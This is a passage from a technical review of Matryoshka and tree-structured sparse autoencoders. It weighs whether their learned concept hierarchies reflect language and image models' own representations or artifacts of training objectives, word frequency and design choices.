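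In trained dictionaries, early and late latents differ most clearly in how often they are active. Bussmann and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents in five groups and reported how many latents are active per token at each dictionary size. Subtracting each figure from the next gives the number of active latents per token in each group, and dividing that by the group's size gives the average rate at which its latents are active.

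| Latents | Active per token | Average share of tokens on which each is active |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2,304 | 22 | 0.95% |
| 2,305–4,608 | 3 | 0.13% |
| 4,609–9,216 | 2 | 0.04% |
| 9,217–18,432 | 2 | 0.02% |
| 18,433–36,864 | 3 | 0.02% |

The first group has 6% of the latents but accounts for about two thirds of the activity. Its latents are active roughly 60 times as often as those in the last group, though the exact ratio depends on rounding. Bussmann and colleagues say the early latents are active more often because they take part in several reconstructions. This explanation fits the calculation above.

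These are averages, and the groups overlap. In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) used a five-group Matryoshka SAE for Gemma 2 2B to analyze 200 sentences that people had listened to in a brain scanner. Every group contained at least one latent active in 197 or more of the sentences, and between 37 and 51 latents active in at least 50, although the first group has only 128 latents and the last has 24,576. A latent in a late group is therefore not necessarily rare. The common latents in late groups may be weak wherever they are active, and so remove little error, but Lepori and colleagues do not report their strengths.

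They do describe some of the latents that best predicted brain activity, and these give an idea of what each group contains.

| Group | Latents | What they respond to |
|---|---|---|
| First (128 latents) | 16 | destruction, failure or error |
| | 40 | informal talk of emotions and relationships |
| | 44 and 71 | the first token of a text |
| | 49 | possessive pronouns, such as "his" and "their" |
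| | 79 | places and scenes |
| | 94 | public figures involved in events |
| Second (384 latents) | 389 | questions |
| Third (1,536 latents) | 1916 | consequences or results of processes |

Some of the early latents represent broad subjects, as the method's users expect. But others represent possessive pronouns, which are a small, closed set of very common words, or the first token, which is a position in the text. It is also hard to see why failure should be more general than consequences. The researchers chose this small sample for its relation to brain activity, so it cannot show what is typical of each group, but it does show that an early latent need not represent a general concept.

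Lepori and colleagues also found that the first 128 latents predicted responses in the brain's language areas better than the other 30,000-plus latents combined. They interpret this as a sign that these areas track general features of language. A shortage of active latents in the late groups does not explain the result, since each group has a similar number of latents that are active in many sentences. However, the first group could also do better because it contains the directions along which the model's activations vary most, whatever those directions mean.

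For the small model trained on children's stories, the evidence consists of examples. Bussmann and colleagues report that a Matryoshka SAE with about 25,000 latents has concepts at several levels of generality: a broad latent for female words, another for female names without gaps, and separate ones for "Lily" and "Sue". But words like "she" and "her" are also very common, so frequency alone could explain why the dictionary keeps the broad latent. Their trees for this model do not help to decide whether it does, because they link separately trained SAEs, not the groups of one Matryoshka dictionary.

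### Comparing position with generality

The image-model experiment in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* comes closest to directly testing a latent's position against a taxonomy. Its dictionary sizes matched the tree of species from kingdoms to families. A latent has a depth of 2 if its top images share a phylum but come from several classes. A depth of 3 corresponds to a class and 4 to an order.

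| Group | Average depth | Average similarity of images | Lowest and highest similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 | 0.06 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.30 |
| 3 | 3.85 | 0.09 | 0.03 to 0.29 |
| 4 | 3.86 | 0.16 | 0.03 to 0.69 |
| 5 | 4.06 | 0.24 | −0.05 to 0.76 |

Depth tends to increase from group to group, but all five averages lie roughly between the levels of class and order. The three latents in the first group, which might have represented kingdoms, are more specific on average than those in the second. This may be because the measure uses only the 16 images that activate each latent most. A latent for animals that activates most strongly on birds would look like a latent for birds, just as the mixed latent in the example looks like one for dogs.

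The similarity scores measure how alike a latent's images are across its whole range of activity. They rise steadily from the first group to the last, which supports the expected order better than the depths do. The most specific latents come late, but the last group ranges from latents with nearly identical images to latents whose images have nothing visible in common.

Grandien and colleagues got a less favorable result when they trained six kinds of SAE on three image encoders, including the one in Google's Gemma 4. They called one latent the parent of another if it was usually active when the other was, and counted the link as correct if the child's images were more alike than the parent's. Ordinary SAEs did well on this test, but Matryoshka SAEs with nested dictionary sizes scored near chance, and most of their latents were active on varied images. They suggest that nesting reduces absorption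 but limits joint activity mainly to abstract features.

This is evidence about linked pairs, not about position, since the links come from joint activity alone. The measure is also ambiguous, because low similarity can indicate either a general concept or a blend of unrelated ones. A latent for animals is active on varied images, but so is a latent that mixes dogs with armchairs. A narrow dictionary can produce both kinds of latent.

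No study of a trained Matryoshka SAE on a language model appears to have separated generality from frequency. Doing so would require comparing latents that remove about the same amount of error but represent concepts with different numbers of descendants in WordNet. For example, latents for "invertebrate", a rare but general concept, and "dollar", a common but specific one, could be compared after matching each with latents of similar frequency and strength. If general concepts still came earlier among matched latents, the order would reflect meaning as well as frequency and strength. Otherwise, it would be safer to treat a latent's position as a measure of how much it contributes to reconstruction.

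### Blended concepts in the early groups

The mixture in the one-place example also appears in a trained SAE. *Feature Hedging* trained an SAE with a single latent on artificial vectors built from a parent feature and one child, both of strength 1. A quarter of the vectors contained the parent, and a fifth of those also contained the child. The latent's vector was mostly the parent, but its alignment with the child was about a quarter of its alignment with the parent, close to the 0.24 predicted by the formula for the best mixture.

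This blending is called hedging. It results from the reconstruction error, whereas absorption results from sparsity. When one feature implied the other, a stronger sparsity penalty did not remove hedging. Adding some of the child to the latent does not make the latent active on more tokens, so the penalty does not discourage it. Hedging can also occur without a hierarchy. When two features tended not to occur together, the single latent combined one with a negative amount of the other.

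To look for hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. If an old latent contained part of a concept that now had its own latent, the old vector should lose that part. They measured how far the old vectors moved along the new ones, beyond the movement expected along random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, the effect was much larger in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size they tried.

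In one case, they added a single latent, which responded to references to style sheets in web page code. The old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an attribute that links a page to style sheets and other files. The "rel" latent had apparently contained part of the more specific concept until that concept had its own latent.

The early groups of a Matryoshka dictionary have to reconstruct activation vectors without the later groups, so they behave like small SAEs and should have the same problem. The label "animal" may then be a better description of where an early latent is active than of what its vector contains. Steering by adding that vector to an activation could favor dogs over other animals, which a pure animal vector should not do.

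Giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss reduces this pressure. *Feature Hedging* reports that cutting the weight by a quarter at each smaller size gave better results than equal weights on several tests, including how well individual latents identify concepts. But lower weights also bring back some absorption, and the researchers do not expect one set of weights to suit every feature. What an early latent represents therefore depends on the loss weights as well as on the language model.

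### Who chooses the number of levels

The experimenter also chooses how many groups there are and where each one ends. For the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, the first group has 2,048 latents in the main experiment by Bussmann and colleagues and 128 in *Feature Hedging*. Anyone who reads the groups as levels of generality would therefore call latent 1,000 a top-level concept in Bussmann and colleagues' dictionary and a third-level concept in the *Feature Hedging* one.

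Bussmann and colleagues compared dictionaries with three, five and ten groups. With three, the SAE preserved more of the model's predictive accuracy but had more absorption. With ten, absorption fell slightly, but predictive accuracy and the interpretability of the latents got much worse. They concluded that the exact number is not critical and that five is a reasonable compromise. These are good practical reasons to use five groups, but they aren't evidence that the model has five levels of concepts.

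The number of groups also doesn't have to match the number of levels among the latents. In an SAE with nested dictionary sizes, Grandien and colleagues linked about 1,000 latents into a hierarchy, but on average only two were at the third level or deeper. A different Matryoshka design, which nests the number of active latents instead of the dictionary size, had more than 1,100 latents at those levels. Both used the same image vectors, so the difference in depth comes from the training method.

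If the model had a few distinct levels, dictionary sizes that matched the boundaries between them might work noticeably better than others. Bussmann and colleagues did not search for such sizes, but they tried drawing the sizes at random for each batch, which leaves no fixed boundaries. The results were similar to those with fixed sizes, with small losses on two tests. This is the expected result if the amount of error that latents remove declines gradually, without breaks that correspond to levels.

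## Whether the learned hierarchy is found in the model or imposed by training

Two dictionaries can reconstruct the same activation vectors exactly even if only one of them contains a hierarchy. The training objective then determines which one an SAE learns, so a hierarchy in the dictionary does not prove that the model has one.

### Two dictionaries for the same vectors

Suppose the animal direction and the refinements for "bird", "fish" and "mammal" have length one and are at right angles to one another. The vectors for bird, fish and mammal are each the animal direction plus the matching refinement, so each has length √2, or about 1.41. One dictionary has a latent for each whole concept, and the other has an "animal" latent and a latent for each of the three refinements.

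| | Whole concepts | "Animal" plus refinements |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in the dictionary | 3 | 4 |
| Active latents per vector | 1 | 2 |
| Total strength per vector | 1.41 | 2 |
| Error of the full dictionary | 0 | 0 |
| Average error with only the first latent | 1.33 | 1 |

The last row is for the case where the three concepts are equally common and "bird" comes first in the whole-concept dictionary. The "bird" latent reconstructs birds perfectly but is inactive on fish and mammals, which leaves an error of 2 on each. The "animal" latent leaves an error of 1 on all three.

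The full dictionaries reconstruct the vectors equally well. As in the earlier owl example, sparsity favors whole concepts. If the smallest dictionary has one latent, nesting favors "animal", but only if the refinements are less than 1.41 times as strong as the animal direction. Blending "animal" with some of each refinement would lower the first latent's error further, to 0.67.

The vectors could also come from a model that has no separate animal direction. Any two of the vectors for birds, fish and mammals have a cosine of 0.5, and they might be this similar only because the words occur in similar sentences. A Matryoshka SAE would still learn an early latent for what the three vectors share, and a person would probably label it "animal".

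Zhang and colleagues calculated how a related choice depends on the price of an active latent. They considered vectors that contain several members of a family at once, such as apple, banana and pear. The fruit direction has length one, each refinement has length α, and k members are present. If each active latent costs λ, a separate latent for every member costs λk in total and leaves no error. A single fruit latent costs λ but leaves an error of α²k, so it is cheaper when

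λ > α²k / (k − 1).

When two members are present, the single latent has the lower loss if the sparsity penalty per active latent is above 2α². With four members, the threshold drops to 1.33α², and with only one, the single latent never has the lower loss. The best dictionary for the same vectors can therefore change with the penalty.

Zhang and colleagues compared the losses on simulated data and found that the switch came within 15% of the predicted penalty in all 30 settings. Trained top-k SAEs switched about where the theory predicted in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, which had the largest families, the dictionaries kept a parent latent alongside latents for the refinements, a mixture the formula omits.

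### Artificial trees

With artificial data, researchers know the correct dictionary because they choose the features. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs with 20 latents on 20-dimensional vectors generated from a tree of features. In the ordinary SAE, parent latents were inactive when a child feature was present, and the child latents' vectors contained the parent's direction. The Matryoshka SAE learned vectors close to the true ones and kept parent latents active alongside their children.

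In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa and colleagues extended this test to see whether SAEs also preserve the relations between siblings. Their tree has 20 concepts. Eleven are at the top level, and three of these have three children each. Every vector contains one top-level concept and at most one of its children. Vectors at different levels are at right angles, but the researchers raised the cosine similarity between siblings from 0 to 0.9.

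One paper compared Matryoshka and ordinary SAEs with a matching-pursuit SAE, which chooses its latents one at a time. After each choice, the unexplained part of the vector is at right angles to the latent just chosen. This property suits a dictionary of parent concepts and their refinements.

| Cosine between siblings | Ordinary SAEs | Matryoshka SAE | Matching-pursuit SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Children absorb their parents | Some runs separate the levels but push siblings apart | Recovers all vectors and strengths |
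| 0.3 | Absorption, with some sibling similarity preserved | Separates the levels in some runs and loses sibling similarity | Recovers all vectors and strengths |
| 0.6 | Preserve part of the sibling similarity | Loses sibling similarity | Keeps the levels and part of the sibling similarity |
| 0.9 | Preserve some similarity among children | Performs poorly | Keeps the levels but loses sibling similarity |

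Hedging could explain why the Matryoshka SAE pushes siblings apart. In the earlier example with four equally common animals, the true refinements are at right angles, but the later latents that correct for the mixed first latent have a cosine of −0.33 with one another. A negative cosine between siblings in a Matryoshka dictionary may therefore come from training.

The comparison has some weaknesses. In two of the four Matryoshka runs shown for unrelated siblings, the SAE failed to identify which features were present. This may be partly because Costa and colleagues trained for 15,000 steps, compared with 40,000 in the original experiment. They also let the matching-pursuit SAE add latents until little remained to explain, but held the others to the true average of 1.36 active latents. In addition, features at different levels of the data are at right angles, the arrangement that suits matching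 pursuit.

Like other tree-shaped benchmarks, this one does not measure how often a method reports a tree that doesn't exist. Researchers need to know that rate before they trust a hierarchy from a language model.

Matching pursuit gave a very different result on real data. Grandien and colleagues linked latents that were usually active together in SAEs trained on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The matching-pursuit SAE produced no links, and on Gemma 4's image vectors it produced only one parent with its children. Grandien and colleagues attribute this to the training method, which makes similar latents less likely to be active together. But in the artificial tree, the same method kept parents and children active together. The image vectors may lack this kind of tree, or the method may fail to recover it in larger dictionaries.

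Costa and colleagues' experiments on a language model were preliminary and did not test for a hierarchy. They found that latents active on the same token had less similar vectors in matching-pursuit SAEs than in other SAEs, much as they had found for images. They concluded that the effect does not depend on the data. The effect is therefore weak evidence about how any particular model organizes concepts.

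### The cost of nesting

One argument that nested dictionaries fit language models is that nesting makes reconstruction only slightly worse. With 40 active latents per token, Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B's activations, compared with 72% for an ordinary SAE. With more active latents, the model predicted text about equally well with either SAE's reconstructions. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that the Matryoshka latents may capture the model's own representations better, even though they reconstruct the activations less accurately.

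Nesting might have hurt the dictionary's performance more if it fit the vectors poorly. But the full dictionary has 65,536 latents, which gives it plenty of room to compensate for constraints on the first 2,048. The argument would be much stronger if the same nesting clearly hurt performance more on vectors with no hierarchy.

### Dictionaries with built-in links

Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE and similar designs link specific latents to one another, which a Matryoshka SAE does not do. Some of those links exist only because the design requires them.

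Muchane and colleagues' SAE gives each general latent its own children. They trained it on a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, and it reconstructed the vectors better than an ordinary top-k SAE at every size they compared. A version with 64 children per general latent matched an ordinary SAE that needed about four times as much computation.

The tree's better results may come from its extra active latents rather than its hierarchy. Both designs kept 32 general latents active, but each one in the tree could also activate one child, so up to 64 latents contributed to a reconstruction. An ordinary SAE with 64 active latents would be a fairer comparison. Reassigning the children to random parents and retraining would show whether the specific groupings matter.

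The tree also had less absorption of first-letter features and fewer duplicate latents for different languages. Muchane and colleagues translated 1,000 English passages and compared the eight strongest latents at the end of each passage. For English and French, an average of 8.4 out of a possible 16 latents appeared in only one of the two lists, compared with 9.8 for the ordinary SAE. These improvements are useful, but they don't show whether the children belong under their parents.

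Muchane and colleagues rely on examples of parent and child latents. A "marriage" latent has children for marriage, engagement and divorce, and a "Bay Area" latent has a child for Stanford. The children are clearly related to their parents, but not always as subtypes, since divorce is not a kind of marriage.

The results for "Queen" fit a tree less well. In dictionaries trained on whitened unembedding vectors, the word activated separate general latents for kings, women and words that start with "qu", but the child latents under these three were almost inactive. The dictionaries therefore represented "Queen" mainly as a combination of general features, even though their design provides for specific concepts under each parent. Without whitening, the latents had no coherent meaning, so this hierarchy also depends on how researchers prepare the vectors.

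Grandien and colleagues tested the same design on images, and the children were reliably active with their parents, as the design requires. But many of the children were more general than their parents or had no clear meaning. Every run produced 361 parents with 16 children each because the experimenters fixed those numbers in advance. A dictionary can therefore have a regular hierarchy of latents without a corresponding hierarchy of concepts.

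### Trained links and links drawn afterwards

Luo and colleagues come closer to separating the effect of the design from the effect of the data. They compared their linked SAEs with separately trained SAEs of the same sizes, whose latents they linked afterwards by similarity. The table gives the average activation coverage of the links.

| Activation vectors | Links trained with the SAEs | Links drawn afterwards |
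|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | 0.752 | 0.651 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 0.769 | 0.662 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.800 | 0.729 |
| Qwen3 4B, layer 18 | 0.347 | 0.309 |

Training the links raised coverage in every case, but it was designed to do so. The penalty pulls a parent's contribution towards the sum of its children's, and training also occasionally replaces the parent's contribution with theirs. Both steps encourage parents and children to be active on the same tokens.

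Luo and colleagues also tested what each step contributes. They predicted that a parent would be active whenever at least one of its children was, and counted the mismatches. The mismatch score was 36.1 for links drawn afterwards, 29.7 with replacement alone, about 22.2 with the penalty alone and 21.3 with both. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the penalty, which trains the latents to agree.

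The links drawn after training tell us more about the model, because those SAEs were not rewarded for producing them. The matched parent was active on about two thirds or more of the tokens where the child was active in Gemma 2 2B, but inactive on more than two thirds of them in Qwen3 4B. Luo and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatches come from their method or from activations that are not hierarchical.

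The number of latents in the tree is not evidence either, because Luo and colleagues chose to leave 20% of latents out. Including those latents raised the mismatch score from 21.3 to 24.0, but adding the weakest matches would probably raise it in any dictionary.

They also asked a language model to judge 5,000 of the trained links, and it accepted a larger share of these than of the links drawn afterwards. But they asked only whether one latent was a more specific version of the other, not which one, so a link with parent and child reversed could have passed.

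### Two readings of feature splitting

Bussmann and colleagues treat feature splitting as a flaw in the dictionary and call such failures "artifacts of myopic training objectives". Luo and colleagues instead take splitting as a sign of hierarchy in the model and use it to build their tree.

When a punctuation latent splits into latents for commas and question marks, the model represents punctuation in general under both readings. The readings differ mainly on how the dictionary should treat that general concept. An earlier result by Leask and colleagues, which Bussmann and colleagues cite, fits either reading. When Leask's team doubled the size of a dictionary, only about a third of the latents in the larger one represented something new. The rest represented concepts similar to those in the smaller dictionary, but more sparsely.

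Splitting can also occur without any levels in the model. Suppose activation vectors are spread evenly around a circle. A small dictionary divides the circle into four equal arcs and a larger one divides it into eight, with each latent active only on its own arc. If the two sets of boundaries are placed independently, half of the smaller arcs lie entirely within a larger one, so their coverage is 1. Each of the others crosses a boundary, and its best parent covers 75% of it on average. Average coverage is therefore 0.875, higher than any figure in Luo and colleagues' table, although no part of the circle is more general than another.

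The circle example shows that high coverage between a coarse dictionary and a fine one is possible without a hierarchy. It is not the right baseline for activation vectors, which have far more dimensions. A suitable baseline would be SAEs trained on artificial vectors that are spread like the model's but have no hierarchy.

The two cases should also give different results when dictionary training starts from different random values. If the model has distinct kinds of concepts, separate runs should divide them in the same places, but if the concepts are spread evenly around a circle, the boundaries would move from run to run.

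### Agreement across runs and methods

Grandien and colleagues trained each type of SAE three times on CLIP vectors. The top-k SAE had about 2,120 linked latents and the Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionary sizes had about 1,012, with standard deviations of 42 and 99. They conclude that the learned structures are not sensitive to the training process. But two runs could each link about 1,000 latents in entirely different ways, so stable counts do not establish that the links are stable. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* cautions that nesting does not guarantee the same useful latents across runs or levels of sparsity.

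Even complete agreement between runs with the same objective would be limited evidence that the hierarchy is in the model. The Matryoshka loss favors latents that remove a lot of error, so separate runs could agree on an order that has little to do with generality. Agreement between methods with different objectives would be better evidence.

The top-k SAE's training objective has no term for levels, yet about a third of its latents formed links, with children usually more specific than their parents and siblings similar to one another. This is some of the best evidence that an SAE can find a hierarchy of meanings without being trained to, though it comes from images. The latents' activations were less consistent than their meanings would suggest. When a parent was active, its children often were not, and the activation strengths of parents and children did not rise and fall together.

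One of the odder groups in CLIP also seems to come from the model. In the Matryoshka design that nests the number of active latents, a latent for "pool" had children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. These look very different, so the link probably comes from CLIP's training captions, where the word "pool" covers both water and billiards. The SAE saw no captions, and it seems unlikely that its training objective produced this grouping by itself. The example shows that an SAE can pick up a model's own groupings, but similar vectors for the different kinds of pool would be enough to produce this group, even if CLIP had no separate level for "pool".

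Other properties of the hierarchies varied with the training method. The differences between types of SAE were broadly the same for CLIP, Gemma 4's image encoder and a third model trained only on images. Grandien and colleagues conclude that the main difficulties come from how researchers train SAEs rather than from the vectors.

### Untrained models and data without levels

A model with random weights has learned no concepts, so a semantic hierarchy in its dictionary would suggest that training the dictionary can impose one. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on randomly initialized Pythia models of many sizes. They found that, in many settings, these SAEs scored about as well on reconstruction and automated interpretability as those for trained models. They recommend routinely comparing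 with random models and using more specific measures of how abstract a latent is.

These scores do not assess links between latents, but the same comparison would work well for Matryoshka SAEs. The text given to an untrained model still contains many commas and few mentions of owls, so word frequency could influence the order of its latents. But we would not expect an untrained model to represent owls and trout with a shared animal direction. If early latents for broad subjects appeared only in the trained model, that would be evidence that their content comes from the model. Word frequency would be a likely explanation for the order if it were otherwise similar in both models.

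*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a different control, which keeps the trained model but freezes part of the SAE at random values. In one version, the frozen part is the dictionary vectors. Applying this version to a Matryoshka dictionary would show how many high-coverage links appear even when its vectors are untrained.

Artificial data without a hierarchy would complete the comparison. Shen and colleagues' artificial data come close because they include features without parents, but most of the features have parents.

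A Matryoshka SAE trained on completely independent features would still order them by how much error each one removes. A supposed parent would be unlikely to have high coverage of its child unless it was active almost everywhere. Features that often occur together without one being more general, such as "doctor" and "hospital", would make a harder and more realistic test.

### Interventions on a parent

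Interventions can help distinguish the two dictionaries because their effects depend on how later layers use the vector. For example, a researcher could remove the animal direction from activation vectors for owls, trout and horses. If later layers use that direction separately, the model should lose facts about all three that depend on their being animals, but keep facts specific to owls. If later layers respond to "owl" only as a whole, removing part of its vector should weaken the model's recall of both kinds of fact.

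Zhang and colleagues added directions for WordNet families to Pythia 160M's activation vectors at layer 6. They then measured how much the model's score for the correct parent category rose relative to the alternatives.

| Direction added | Median change in the parent category's lead |
|---|---|
| Parent | +0.0523 |
| Child | +0.0523 |
| Parent, reversed | −0.0474 |
| Random | −0.0003 |

The parent direction had a real but small effect, changing the odds by about 5%. The child direction had the same effect, so the experiment does not show that the model uses a separate parent direction. A child direction would also shift the model toward the parent category if it contained the parent direction, or if the model simply associated "apple" with "fruit". Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to the family's directions as a group, and propose repeating the test after removing the overlap between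 the parent and child directions.

They measured the effect only on the parent category, not on the category's other members. Sakata and colleagues changed which parent the model named, but they also didn't check what else it predicted. Chanin and colleagues showed that the model used the S direction inside a latent for "short", but this result was about spelling and covered only one word.

Researchers could test a Matryoshka dictionary directly by suppressing its early "animal" latent on tokens for many kinds of animal, then checking how well the model predicts facts that all animals share, such as needing food, and facts specific to each kind. They would also need to suppress other latents of similar strength for comparison, because removing any large part of an activation vector can disrupt predictions. If suppressing the "animal" latent affected predictions of the shared facts for owls,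 trout and horses alike, and suppressing the others did not, the training objective alone could not explain the result.
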